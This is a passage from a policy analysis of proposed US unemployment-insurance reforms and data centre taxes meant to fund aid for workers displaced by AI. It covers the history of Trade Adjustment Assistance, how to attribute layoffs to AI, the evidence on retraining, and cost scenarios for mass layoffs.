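- **Research and development credits**, which the October release lists but the August white paper did not.

The white paper would also deny favourable tax treatment to rent that new data centres pay to property investment trusts.

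#### How much it might raise

Neither the white paper nor the October release gives a revenue figure. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, 2026) estimates that a narrower bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That bill would only end bonus depreciation for AI data centres, with an exception for the greenest buildings, so the estimate does not cover Wyden's package. All three work for the Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes on investment.

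Their yearly figures are more useful than the total. Warner's bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036. A company that buys $1 billion of servers can deduct $1 billion from its taxable profits with or without bonus depreciation. Ending bonus depreciation would delay the deduction, so the government would collect more tax now and less later. This temporary revenue could pay for new computers at state agencies, but not for a permanent allowance.

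The excise tax could bring in money every year. At 2 per cent, it would raise $2 billion from each $100 billion of taxable receipts, if companies did not change their behaviour in response. Funding a Jobseeker Allowance that cost $13 billion would take $650 billion of taxable receipts.

#### Is the money reserved for workers?

The Finance Committee's headline describes the excise tax as a way "to Fund Worker Assistance". In August its staff were still asking for comments on how to use the revenue, and said only that Wyden thought helping people harmed by AI should be a priority. The October release mentions no dedicated fund, and the draft unemployment bill's table of contents lists no section that draws on the tax. The tax and the benefits are in separate bills, so Congress could pass either without the other. To reserve the money by law, Congress would have to pay it into a special account,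 as it does with fuel taxes for roads.

Reserving data centre tax revenue for unemployment benefits would have one advantage. If AI replaced workers, payroll tax revenue would fall just when more people needed benefits, while data centre tax revenue would probably grow. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues more broadly that AI now contributes little in tax and that job losses would reduce the tax base further. But an ordinary recession could cut data centre tax revenue and raise unemployment at the same time, and benefits would have to continue whatever the tax raised.

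### Objections from employers, states and fiscal conservatives

Employers can rightly object that Congress would be making people more expensive to employ just as AI offers an alternative, but the effect is probably small. The extra $132 a worker in the earlier example is less than 0.2 per cent of a $75,000 salary, and over time employers usually recover much of a payroll tax by raising wages more slowly. The effect would be larger for part-time jobs in a state with a low wage base, which is another reason to raise the base.

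States have a stronger complaint, because they would have to write new laws by January 2028 and most would start with too little in reserve. Some would have to choose between a sharp tax rise and new federal loans. Wyden's argument that common minimums stop states from undercutting each other does not solve this timing problem. Congress could phase in the higher maximums over several years, or pay part of the increase at first.

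Fiscal conservatives worry mainly that full federal funding would weaken states' incentive to control costs. A state that pays half of EB has some financial reason to get people back to work and catch errors. The draft's 26-week minimum would prevent the most obvious abuse, in which a state cuts its regular weeks so that the federal programme takes over sooner, but it would not restore the state's stake in the later weeks. Keeping a state share of perhaps 10 per cent would restore that stake, though it would cost states money when they could least afford it.

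Conservatives can also point out that the federal accounts already owed the Treasury $21 billion in September 2025, and that the sponsors have not published an estimate of what their promises would cost. Supporters can argue that Congress spends heavily on the unemployed in every deep recession anyway, and that a permanent programme would make that spending more predictable. But they still need to say who would pay for the Jobseeker Allowance in ordinary years, when no emergency justifies borrowing.

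The Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry group, opposes the data centre tax. Its *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026) treats the lost tax breaks as penalties on one kind of building. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* found that specialists with different politics all preferred neutral taxes, which treat similar investments alike. The white paper counters that companies are already spending about $700 billion on data centres this year and need no encouragement. *Response to Senator Wyden’s Data Center Public Investment excise tax proposal* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, supports ending the breaks. The neutrality argument is strong for bonus depreciation, which other industries would keep, but weaker for opportunity zones, because that break is itself a special favour and is meant for low-income areas, which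 gain few lasting jobs from a data centre.

The excise tax raises a harder problem, because a small share of receipts can be a large share of profit. At the 4 per cent rate used by Lautz and colleagues, an operator with $100 million of receipts and $90 million of costs would owe $4 million, or 40 per cent of its profit. With costs of $98 million, it would owe twice its profit. Large companies could absorb the tax or raise their prices, but a smaller firm that rents out computing power on thin margins might not survive. Lautz and colleagues also warn that companies could build data centres abroad instead, and the white paper leaves open how to treat those that serve American customers.

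A tax on profits would avoid the first problem, but companies can often shift profits to lower-tax countries, while a data centre is hard to hide. The white paper presents its package as an addition to a higher corporate tax rate. *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026) notes that the plan was milder than the nationwide halt to new data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed, which would raise no money for unemployed workers.

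## Transition Wages and the case for a separate AI programme

Transition Wages, which would provide income during retraining, are the only benefit in Wyden's draft tied to job losses caused by AI. The United States has tied help to the cause of a layoff before. From 1962 until Congress let it lapse in 2022, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) supported workers who lost jobs to imports, but officials struggled to identify them.

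### What workers would get

The Senate Finance Committee says Transition Wages are for workers "displaced by AI disruption". Blake describes a wider group, people displaced by technological change. A cashier who lost a job to ordinary self-checkout machines would fit Blake's description but perhaps not the committee's. Neither account specifies the weekly payment, what training would count or who would decide that AI had caused a job loss.

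Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support during retraining, but also cites Roll Call as reporting income support for up to two years. Both could be right if the 26 weeks come on top of unemployment insurance (UI) and the two years include it. The table uses the 26 weeks of regular benefits in the draft and the highest level of Extended Benefits (EB) in the 2025 bill.

| | Regular benefits | EB | Retraining weeks | Total |
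|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB off | 26 | 0 | 26 | 52 |
| EB at its highest level | 26 | 52 | 26 | 104 |

The second total is exactly two years. This reading is only an inference from the arithmetic, and the two years could instead be a separate limit on Transition Wages. The difference matters most when unemployment is low, because under the first reading a laid-off clerk would then have a year of income, enough for a certificate in medical coding but not for a two-year nursing degree.

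The U.S. Senate draft covers tuition in a separate section, titled "Transition scholarship pilot program". Pilots normally reach only some places or people, so a worker might get an income while retraining but no help with tuition. Pell Grants, the main federal grants for students, would fill part of the gap, but they normally exclude anyone with a bachelor's degree, which many software developers and designers have. A version for short job-training courses, which began in July 2026, is open to people with bachelor's degrees.

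### A layoff with two causes

Suppose a marketing agency employs ten copywriters, who each write ten pieces a month. In January it buys an AI system that lets each of them write 12.5. In February it loses a client that ordered half of the 100 monthly pieces. In March it cuts the team to four, who can write the remaining 50 with the new system.

AI accounts for either one or two of the six job losses, depending on which change is counted first. The AI system alone would have led the agency to cut two of its ten writers, and losing the client alone would have led it to cut five. If the lost client is counted first, only one of the six losses is left to attribute to AI. There is no way to tell from the agency's accounts which writers lost their jobs because of AI.

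The case is harder because the number of losses caused by AI depends on why the client left. If the client now writes its own copy with AI, AI caused all six losses. If it went bankrupt, AI caused one or two. If it moved to a cheaper agency that uses AI more heavily, the answer depends on how far back the investigator traces the cause, and the first agency may never learn why it lost the work.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable, because companies may blame AI when admitting they hired too many people would sound worse to investors. Brookings, a research institution in Washington, notes that critics call this "AI washing". It gives the example of Meta, Facebook's owner, which cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026 and cited a pivot to AI. That could mean AI now does the employees' work, or that the company wants to spend their salaries on computers. Congress would have to decide whether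 a law should count the second reason.

Employers can also choose not to disclose AI's role in layoffs. In March 2025 New York State added a question about automation to the notices that companies must file before large layoffs, and in the first months no company answered yes. More employers would probably say yes, some of them falsely, if doing so brought their former workers federal money at no cost to the company, but few would if it led to a higher tax or bad publicity.

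Better statistics would help only up to a point. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that two senators, one from each party, want the government to collect more data. Fortune (2026) describes one proposal to track layoffs in which AI is "a substantial factor". A count of such layoffs could be useful even if some individual judgements were wrong, but a benefit programme has to decide each case, and every wrong refusal deprives someone of income. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or predict which workers it will displace.

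### How the trade programme decided

Congress faced the same problem with imports. Its first response, in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, offered workers help only if imports were the major factor in their job losses and the rise in imports resulted mainly from a tariff cut that the United States had agreed to. The test was very strict, and no workers qualified until 1969.

In 1974 Congress dropped the link to tariff cuts and required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The law defined this as an important cause, but not necessarily more important than any other. The same change in a test for AI job losses would probably decide the copywriters' case. If the client went bankrupt, AI was not the main cause of the six job losses, so the copywriters would fail the 1962 test. They would have a good argument under the 1974 test, since AI could account for up to a third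 of the cuts.

Under the looser test, large numbers of car workers qualified in fiscal year 1980. The cost of the weekly payments jumped to about $1.6 billion, and Congress cut the payments back the following year.

In its later years the programme worked in two stages:

1. Three or more workers, their union, their employer or a state official petitioned the Labor Department. Investigators examined the employer's sales and often asked its customers whether they had switched to imports. The department was supposed to decide within 40 days.
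2. If the department certified the group, each laid-off member applied to the state for benefits. One decision could cover people who had lost their jobs up to a year before the petition and for two years after the certification.

Certifying whole groups suits AI better than judging each worker's case. It would avoid the impossible question of which copywriters AI replaced, and a federal office could do the work instead of state adjudicators, who already have backlogs. But investigators of import cases had customs records showing what had entered the country, and no such records exist for AI. An investigator could confirm that the employer had bought an AI system, but would have to rely on the employer for how much work the system did.

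Group petitions also favour people who worked together. A freelance illustrator whose clients had all switched to AI images would have no group to petition with, and a graduate nobody had hired would have no layoff to investigate.

The old programme once covered software workers, though not at first. In the early 2000s the department refused help to laid-off programmers, arguing that software was not an "article" like a car or a shirt. Some of them sued, and in 2006 the department changed its policy. Congress extended the programme to service workers in 2009, but that coverage lapsed and returned more than once before ending again in July 2021. Most of the jobs AI threatens are in services, so an AI programme would need to cover service workers from the start.

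### What trade-displaced workers received

The weekly payment was normally the same as the worker's UI benefit. Someone with 26 weeks of regular benefits could receive it for up to 104 more:

| Weeks since benefits began | Payment | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1–26 | Regular UI | The ordinary UI rules |
| 27–52 | Basic trade allowance | Training, unless the state waived it |
| 53–117 | Additional trade allowance | Approved full-time training |
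| 118–130 | Completion allowance | Progress towards finishing the course |

For a clerk with a $500 weekly benefit, the extra weeks could be worth up to $52,000, and the programme also paid for the course. Officials usually gave the limit as 130 weeks, including regular UI. If Wyden's draft counts weeks the same way, that would explain the conflicting reports.

Few workers got that far. In the programme's last years, the department certified roughly 100,000 workers a year, while employers laid off or dismissed around 20 million. Typically, well under half of those certified took part. Some of the rest found jobs quickly, while others did not want full-time training or missed the enrolment deadline.

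The programme ended in stages under a 2015 law that had renewed it with an expiry date. It went back to narrower rules in July 2021, and the department had to stop certifying new groups of workers on 1 July 2022. Workers who were already certified kept their benefits, but people laid off by a factory that applied a month too late got only regular UI and the ordinary training schemes.

### Whether retraining worked

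The two best-known evaluations of TAA reached opposite conclusions. Schochet and colleagues (2012), in research for the Labor Department, matched participants with similar people on ordinary UI. Participants earned much less at first, as expected during training, but in the fourth year they still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. A companion study estimated the programme's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. However, many of these workers finished their courses during the 2008–09 recession, when it was very hard to find work in a new field.

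Hyman (2018) instead compared workers whose petitions happened to reach lenient Labor Department investigators with those whose petitions reached strict ones. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so later differences in pay probably came from the programme. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but the annual gain had disappeared by the end of the decade.

Hyman's comparison is more convincing because it depends less on finding people who look alike on paper. It is also evidence against any programme that must establish the cause of a job loss. The method worked only because similar petitions could succeed or fail depending on who read them, even after decades of practice and with import data available.

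Studies of other training show that earnings gains depend heavily on the course. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) followed laid-off workers in Washington State who went to community college. A year of study raised long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. Technical, mathematics and science courses raised earnings considerably more, while other courses raised them little or not at all.

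A clerk who could take a job at $800 a week straight away would lose $15,600 in income by training for a year on $500 a week instead. If the training led to a 9 per cent raise on the $800, or $72 a week, the clerk would need a little over four years to make up the loss, even with free tuition. The training could therefore be a good investment for a 40-year-old but a poor one for a 62-year-old.

The strongest results come from small programmes that train people for specific local industries. Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent. But the programmes screened applicants and worked closely with employers who were hiring, and most participants had been on low wages. A national scheme for laid-off office workers could not easily copy those conditions. Fortson and colleagues (2017) tested the main federal job-training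 system in a large randomised trial. Personal help from staff raised earnings, but offering money for training as well added no measurable gain within 30 months.

Workers displaced by AI also have more trouble predicting which jobs are safe to retrain for than workers displaced by trade did. A textile worker in 2005 could be fairly sure that imports would not replace nurses or electricians, but a clerk who spends two years learning bookkeeping software may find that AI can do the work by the time the course ends. The draft would do better to pay for short courses linked to current vacancies, and longer ones for occupations that need a licence or physical work.

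### Should help depend on the cause?

Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, argues for general protection in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*. "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders," she writes, because nobody knows which workers AI will displace. A decade ago, she notes, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that no one should train as a radiologist any more, but the profession has since grown. If Congress had created subsidies for displaced radiologists, it would have helped the wrong people. Gimbel would repair UI, which already exists in every state and pays whatever caused the layoff.

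Gimbel's case is strong on eligibility but weaker on whether UI is enough. She herself cites research on telephone operators, who suffered when exchanges became automatic even though later generations found other work. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that long-serving workers who left struggling companies were still losing about 25 per cent of their earnings years later. Half a year of benefits does little to make up for a loss that lasts so long.

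The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, by Mary Beech, came out two days before the draft. It puts a stronger general safety net first, though it does not reject a separate AI programme outright. It lists difficulties a separate programme would face, including three that TAA ran into: setting the eligibility criteria, finding enough money and getting Congress to renew the programme.

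The economist Robert Litan, who has worked on the problem for decades, thinks a new programme is worth building. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) sets out the details and costs of his plan to protect workers from disruption by AI, which Brookings calls a novel strategy. In 2001, he and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance, which covers part of the difference in pay when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job.

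Congress added a version of wage insurance to TAA in 2002. Workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. A clerk who went from $900 a week to $720 would have got $90 a week, or $9,360 in total. Hyman, Kovak and Leive later found that the offer got older workers back into jobs sooner. Wage insurance rewards taking a job, whereas Transition Wages would support people who stay out of work to study. The 62-year-old clerk would probably gain more from wage insurance.

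The draft's answer to Gimbel is that workers can get its other benefits whether or not AI caused their job loss. A copywriter who failed to prove that AI was the cause would not get the retraining income but would still get the higher UI benefit and any extra weeks. This limits the harm from a wrong decision and is the best feature of combining the two approaches in one bill.

It would still be unfair to treat workers who lose their jobs to AI differently from those who lose them to imports. Two people could sit in the same nursing class, one from a call centre that closed because of AI and one from a factory that closed because of imports. Now that TAA has lapsed, only the first would have a programme to pay for the time in class. Supporters could defend the difference if the data centre tax, which is in a separate bill, paid for Transition Wages.

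A separate programme could also help politically by making workers more willing to accept AI. Congress created TAA partly to win support for freer trade in the same way. But a narrow programme has fewer people to defend it when it comes up for renewal. UI covers most employees in every state, and no single vote decides whether it continues. Congress could protect Transition Wages by giving them no expiry date and funding them automatically, as the 2025 bill would do for EB.

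### Evermore and the Employment Service

Michele Evermore objects that the existing UI system should be repaired first. In the September brief for NELP, she compares putting partial solutions on top of today's UI to "building a house on a broken foundation". She recalls that the Labor Department had to keep revising its instructions for the 2020 programmes as new questions arose almost daily.

The draft bill partly addresses this objection because it would also repair general benefits, but agencies would have to set up Transition Wages at the same time. A claimant could move from regular benefits to EB to Transition Wages, each with different conditions. Starting Transition Wages later would avoid much of this difficulty but could miss the first workers who need them.

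Evermore also doubts that mass retraining is the right response. She cites Jacob Leibenluft's study of TAA, which describes the programme as complex and unable to meet the need, and Molly Kinder of Brookings, who argues that "we have to create jobs that people want". Evermore's priority is the Employment Service, the federal-state network that has helped jobseekers find work since 1933. It once played a major part in reemployment but is now badly short of money. Its grants to states were about $675 million in fiscal year 2024, less in cash terms than in the mid-1980s.

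Good evidence supports this kind of help. In 2009 Nevada called in randomly chosen UI claimants for a meeting where one person both checked their eligibility and helped with their job search. Michaelides and colleagues (2012) found these claimants spent about three fewer weeks on benefits. The meetings cost around $200 each and saved several times as much.

Job-search help cannot create vacancies, though. In a French experiment, Crépon and colleagues (2013) found that jobseekers who got intensive help did better partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. If AI eliminated a large share of a town's clerical jobs, better advice would mainly change who got the remaining ones. An adviser could still help a displaced clerk choose a course, or advise against a long one when a suitable job was available.

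No section heading in the draft mentions the Employment Service. This is a missed opportunity, because an interview with a trained adviser would be a sensible condition for Transition Wages and would cost little compared with a year of payments for the wrong course.

Two sections of the draft could help without any proof about AI. One covers short-time compensation, under which an employer cuts everyone's hours and the state pays part of the UI benefit. Before its client left, the marketing agency needed a fifth less labour, so it could have put all ten copywriters on four days a week instead of cutting two jobs. A writer with a $1,000 wage and a $500 benefit would have received $800 from the agency and $100 from the state. Short-time compensation best suits a temporary drop in work, but it would also give people time to train before they lost a job. The other section covers self-employment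 assistance, which lets claimants keep an income while they start a business.

### A test that leaves AI out

Congress could keep Transition Wages but pay them regardless of what caused the job loss. Federal job-training law already defines a "dislocated worker". In the most common case, this is someone who has lost a job, qualifies for UI or has used it up, and is unlikely to return to the same industry or occupation. State staff already make that judgement when deciding who can get help with training, though the training system rarely provides a weekly income. All six copywriters could qualify if copywriting jobs were scarce, whatever the client's reasons for leaving, and so could the factory worker.

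The drawback is cost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that closures or cuts between 2021 and 2023 displaced 2.6 million people who had held their jobs for at least three years, or nearly 870,000 a year in a period of low unemployment. If a third of them drew $500 a week for 26 weeks, Transition Wages would cost about $3.8 billion a year. Two years of payments would raise that to about $15 billion.

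A programme limited to AI would be cheaper, at least at first, but some of the saving would come from turning away people who could not prove why they lost their jobs. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. A general test fits that argument better than an AI test because it does not depend on the forecasts being right. Congress could control the cost by requiring three years in the previous job, starting with 26 weeks of support, and extending it only for courses that lead to a licence or to a job an employer has already offered.

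## Could the system absorb mass AI layoffs?

AI had not caused mass layoffs in the United States by early December 2026. People filed 181,000 initial claims in the last week of November, the fewest since May 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). Thanksgiving makes that week's count unreliable, but the four-week average was also low, at 194,000. Brown (2026) reports in *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* that the average has mostly stayed between about 200,000 and 240,000 since the start of 2022. The system has therefore had no serious test since the pandemic.

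### The job market in late 2026

Unemployment fell from 4.1 per cent in October to 4.0 per cent in November, when 6.9 million people were out of work, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). It fell even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The labour force had shrunk by 1 million over the previous year, and people who leave it no longer count as unemployed (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). If those 1 million people had still been looking for work, unemployment would have been about 4.5 per cent.

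Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, the most for that month since 2022, according to the monthly *Challenger Report* from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs (Blumenfeld, 2026). The total from January to November was 692,510, down 41 per cent from a year earlier.

Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, more than 16 times October's number, and for 142,393 since January, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Challenger data. The companies citing AI now include insurers and consumer product makers as well as technology firms, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

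Even if all 142,393 cuts had led to claims, they would have added only about 3,000 a week. Many will not, because the announced cuts are only plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and it may cut some of those jobs through retirements and resignations. Employers also have reasons to exaggerate or hide AI's role, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) questioned in October whether labour data supported their explanations.

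The evidence on young graduates is more worrying. A recent opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites New York Federal Reserve data showing that their unemployment rate averaged 5.5 per cent over a year. Apart from the brief pandemic peak, that was the highest sustained level since the aftermath of the 2007–09 recession. Economists call the current job market "low-hire, low-fire", which makes a first job hard to find whether or not AI is the cause.

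### Studies of exposed occupations

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed payroll records for millions of US workers. They compared occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones, controlling for changes that affected a whole company. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

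This design rules out general trouble at an employer as the explanation. It is less able to rule out other causes that affected the same occupations, such as technology firms reversing their pandemic hiring, although the result held when the researchers excluded those firms.

Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) studied résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 US companies. After adopting AI, companies employed fewer junior workers than those that had not adopted it, mainly because they hired fewer. There was little sign of extra layoffs.

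Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that, two years after the release of ChatGPT, any average effect of AI on earnings or hours in Denmark was smaller than about 1 per cent. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. An average over all ages can hide losses among the youngest workers, so the Danish and American results may both be right.

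None of these studies goes beyond 2025, and AI systems can now do far more office work than they could then. The studies are more useful for showing where losses begin than for predicting how large they will become.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI job losses are much larger than the losses researchers have measured. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. At 10 per cent, about 17 million people would be unemployed, roughly 10 million more than in November 2026.

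Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that wide adoption of AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of US workers, or around 10 million people, which is similar to the low end of Amodei's range. But they expected unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point during the transition. The two forecasts differ on how quickly people would lose their jobs and how many would find others, which are the factors that matter most for UI.

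### How an AI shock would differ from the pandemic

The pandemic is the obvious precedent for a wave of claims, but it differs from a plausible AI shock in five ways.

| | Pandemic, spring 2020 | AI, judging by the evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weekly claims rose about 31-fold in three weeks | Probably months or years, faster in a recession |
| Permanence | About 78 per cent of unemployed people in April 2020 expected to be called back | Few of the lost jobs would return |
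| Occupations | Mostly restaurants, hotels, shops and personal services | Software, customer service, clerical work, writing and design |
| How jobs disappear | Layoffs | Fewer new hires first, layoffs later |
| Geography | Nearly everywhere, worst in tourist areas | Clusters of exposed employers |

Unemployment claims could rise quickly even if AI spreads gradually, as new technology usually does. Jaimovich and Siu found that most US losses of routine jobs since the 1980s happened during or soon after recessions, when companies were cutting staff anyway. An employer that buys an AI system during an expansion may likewise wait until the next recession to reduce its workforce.

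Job losses from AI may last longer than those from the pandemic. A waiter whose restaurant closed in March 2020 needed money within days but often had a job to go back to by the summer. A copywriter whose occupation is shrinking may have severance pay for the first month but no comparable job a year later. The pandemic is therefore a good test of how agencies process claims, but the years after 2008, when millions of people were out of work for more than six months, are a much better guide to how the system handles long-term support.

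Low benefit maximums would matter more than they did in 2020, because many workers exposed to AI earn well above average. Congress would also have to pass a new law to raise their payments by a flat $600, as it did then.

**Layoffs or hiring freezes.** A company that stops recruiting produces no claims, so the usual warning signs stay quiet.

California accounts for 20 per cent of the job cuts employers have announced this year, according to Blumenfeld, and its unemployment trust fund is the deepest in debt. Ohio led the country in November with 15,790 announced cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier, and Missouri's rose from 105 to 10,362. A few large employers can change a state's position within a month. The announcements may overstate how concentrated the cuts are if some of the jobs are in other states.

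### One, three and ten million layoffs

A simple formula gives the cost of extra layoffs in regular benefits:

cost = layoffs × share receiving benefits × average weekly benefit × weeks paid

The national average weekly benefit, $451 in mid-2025, is a reasonable starting point. Recipients have recently drawn benefits for about 16 weeks on average. People whose occupation is shrinking would probably draw them for longer, so the table also gives the cost if everyone drew 26 weeks.

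The least certain input to the table is the share of laid-off workers who receive benefits, assumed here to be half. In 2025, 28 per cent of all unemployed people received UI, but only about 38 per cent of unemployed people had been laid off, going by Cramer and Nunn's figures for 2024. If all recipients had been laid off, about 74 per cent of unemployed laid-off workers were receiving benefits. Some laid-off workers also find a job before they claim, which lowers the share.

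With 1 million layoffs and 26 weeks of benefits, the sum is 1,000,000 × 0.5 × $451 × 26, or about $5.9 billion.

| Extra layoffs | People receiving benefits | Cost at 16 weeks | Cost at 26 weeks | 26-week cost as a share of all trust fund balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500,000 | $3.6 billion | $5.9 billion | 8% |
| 3 million | 1.5 million | $10.8 billion | $17.6 billion | 23% |
| 10 million | 5 million | $36.1 billion | $58.6 billion | 78% |

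The last column compares the cost with the $75.3 billion that the state trust funds held at the end of 2025. The cost depends heavily on the share of laid-off workers who receive benefits. With 10 million layoffs and 26 weeks of benefits, it is about $33 billion if 28 per cent receive them and $87 billion if 74 per cent do. The average weekly payment could also exceed $451 if many of the people laid off were well paid.

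These costs would be on top of the roughly $41 billion that states already pay in a year. They leave out the indirect losses that follow when unemployed people spend less and other businesses lay off staff. The national comparison also makes the system look stronger than it is, because states cannot share their balances. If a fifth of 1 million layoffs happened in California, 26 weeks of benefits there could cost up to about $1.2 billion, and the state would have to borrow nearly all of it. Even the smallest of the three scenarios would add to California's debt.

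When a state's trust fund runs out, benefits continue because the state can borrow. Late payments and expired benefits hurt the unemployed directly, so a state with a full trust fund could serve them worse than a state in debt if it pays claims more slowly.

### How speed changes what fails first

Whether the system can handle a given number of layoffs depends on how quickly they happen. Three million layoffs add about 58,000 claims a week if they are spread evenly over a year, but 750,000 a week if they happen over four weeks. The claims in the table below include the current average of 194,000 and assume that everyone who loses a job files.

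| Extra layoffs | Period | Total claims a week | What fails first | What the bill would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | One year | 213,000 | Benefit amounts and weeks in the least generous states | Higher payments and at least 26 weeks everywhere |
| 1 million | Four weeks | 444,000 | Processing | Very little |
| 3 million | One year | 252,000 | Duration, as benefits end while EB is off | EB on after about half a year |
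| 3 million | Four weeks | 944,000 | Processing | Very little at first, then earlier EB |
| 10 million | One year | 386,000 | Processing for some months, then trust funds | More weeks at federal expense, but larger state debts |
| 10 million | Four weeks | 2.7 million | Processing everywhere, then trust funds | The same, with a far longer wait for payment |

#### Slow layoffs

One million layoffs over a year would barely change the national claims figures. Agencies have handled 213,000 claims a week for much of the time since 2022. But people would run out of benefits after 12 weeks in Florida or get $235 a week in Mississippi, as they do today.

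Three million layoffs over a year would bring weekly claims to almost exactly their recent peak, a four-week average of 250,750 in June 2023. Agencies already pay one claim in six late and would pay more late, but most would probably cope. The more serious problem would come when regular benefits ran out. If none of the 3 million found work and nothing else changed, unemployment would reach 5.7 per cent. The optional trigger for Extended Benefits begins at 6.5 per cent, so most people would get no extra weeks of benefits.

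The 2025 bill's triggers, if the October draft keeps them, would respond much better. Unemployment would rise by up to 0.15 points a month, and the three-month average would be half a point above its low after roughly five or six months. EB would then begin in every state about when the first people laid off finished their 26 weeks.

Ten million layoffs over a year would double weekly claims. Agencies handled about 660,000 claims a week in early 2009, but they entered that recession with more staff and far more claims than they have now. Agencies would now fall behind for some months while they trained new staff. Funding would be a longer-lasting problem, because only 18 of the 53 programmes hold the recommended reserves and many of the other 35 would have to borrow.

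The bill would make these debts larger. If average benefits rose by half, as in the earlier estimate of its cost to states, 26 weeks of benefits for 5 million people would cost $88 billion, more than all the trust funds hold. Unemployment could reach 9.8 per cent, a rate at which the 2025 version would provide up to 52 more weeks of EB. Paying all 5 million people for those weeks would cost the federal government $176 billion. Most would find work before their benefits ran out, but even a quarter of that sum is $44 billion.

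#### Sudden layoffs

If layoffs all come within a month, claims processing is the first part of the system to fail, whatever the total. Suppose, as in the earlier backlog example, that agencies could decide a quarter more claims than they now receive. One million layoffs in four weeks would leave about 800,000 claims waiting, which would take around four months to clear without extra staff. Three million would leave 2.8 million waiting, which would take more than a year.

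The sudden-layoff scenarios are stress tests, and nobody has published a convincing forecast in which AI causes 3 million layoffs in four weeks, let alone 10 million. But a moderate version is plausible if a recession pushes many employers to act on plans they have already made. Three million layoffs in four weeks would mean 944,000 claims a week, which is above the pre-2020 record but only about a seventh of the worst week of the pandemic.

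The bill would do little for someone waiting in such a backlog, except that agencies would not have to program emergency benefits during the surge.

#### Ten million layoffs over ten years

If the displacement Goldman Sachs describes took ten years, employers would lay off about 1 million extra people a year. Each year would look like the mildest case in the table, and no part of the system would visibly fail. Benefits of 26 weeks would cost about $5.9 billion a year. But many people would use up their benefits without finding similar work, and the bill's triggers might stay off, as they would if unemployment rose by only 0.04 percentage points a month.

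#### Jobs that employers never offer

If AI prevented 3 million hires but caused no layoffs, the formula would give a cost of zero. States would pay no extra benefits, although they would collect less payroll tax than expected. Under current rules, most people who missed out on a first job would receive no benefits.

The Jobseeker Allowance is the only part of the bill that would respond. If half of the 3 million drew the 2025 bill's $250 a week for 26 weeks, the federal government would pay $9.75 billion. The early studies suggest that AI reduces hiring before it causes layoffs, so the allowance could be the first part of the bill to face heavy demand from AI. It is also the part agencies have the least experience running.

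### Monroe's argument that UI is the wrong tool

Maria Monroe, writing for Equitable Growth in July 2026, argues that even a well-repaired UI system could not handle widespread job losses from AI, because it does nothing about a mismatch between workers' skills and the available jobs.

Monroe's main reason is that AI could put people with similar skills out of work in several industries at once. A logistics planner who loses a job at a retailer can normally try a manufacturer or a hospital. If all three have automated planning, the former planners compete for the few jobs left, and each search takes longer. More weeks of benefits would help them pay the rent while they search but would not create vacancies.

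The programme's record also supports Monroe's argument. UI has fallen short even in recessions, the kind of shock it was designed for, and Congress has had to expand it temporarily nine times. Monroe also cites research on the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions, in which many recipients had not found work when their benefits ended, even after Congress had extended them. Their income and spending then dropped sharply unless they could move to another programme, such as food assistance.

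The growth of imports from China after 2000 is a closer parallel to a structural AI shock than either recession. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found that in local areas whose industries faced more competition from these imports, fewer people had jobs and government payments per person rose. Disability insurance accounted for more of the increase than unemployment benefits did. UI stops after a fixed period, so people with no prospect of work had to find longer-lasting support.

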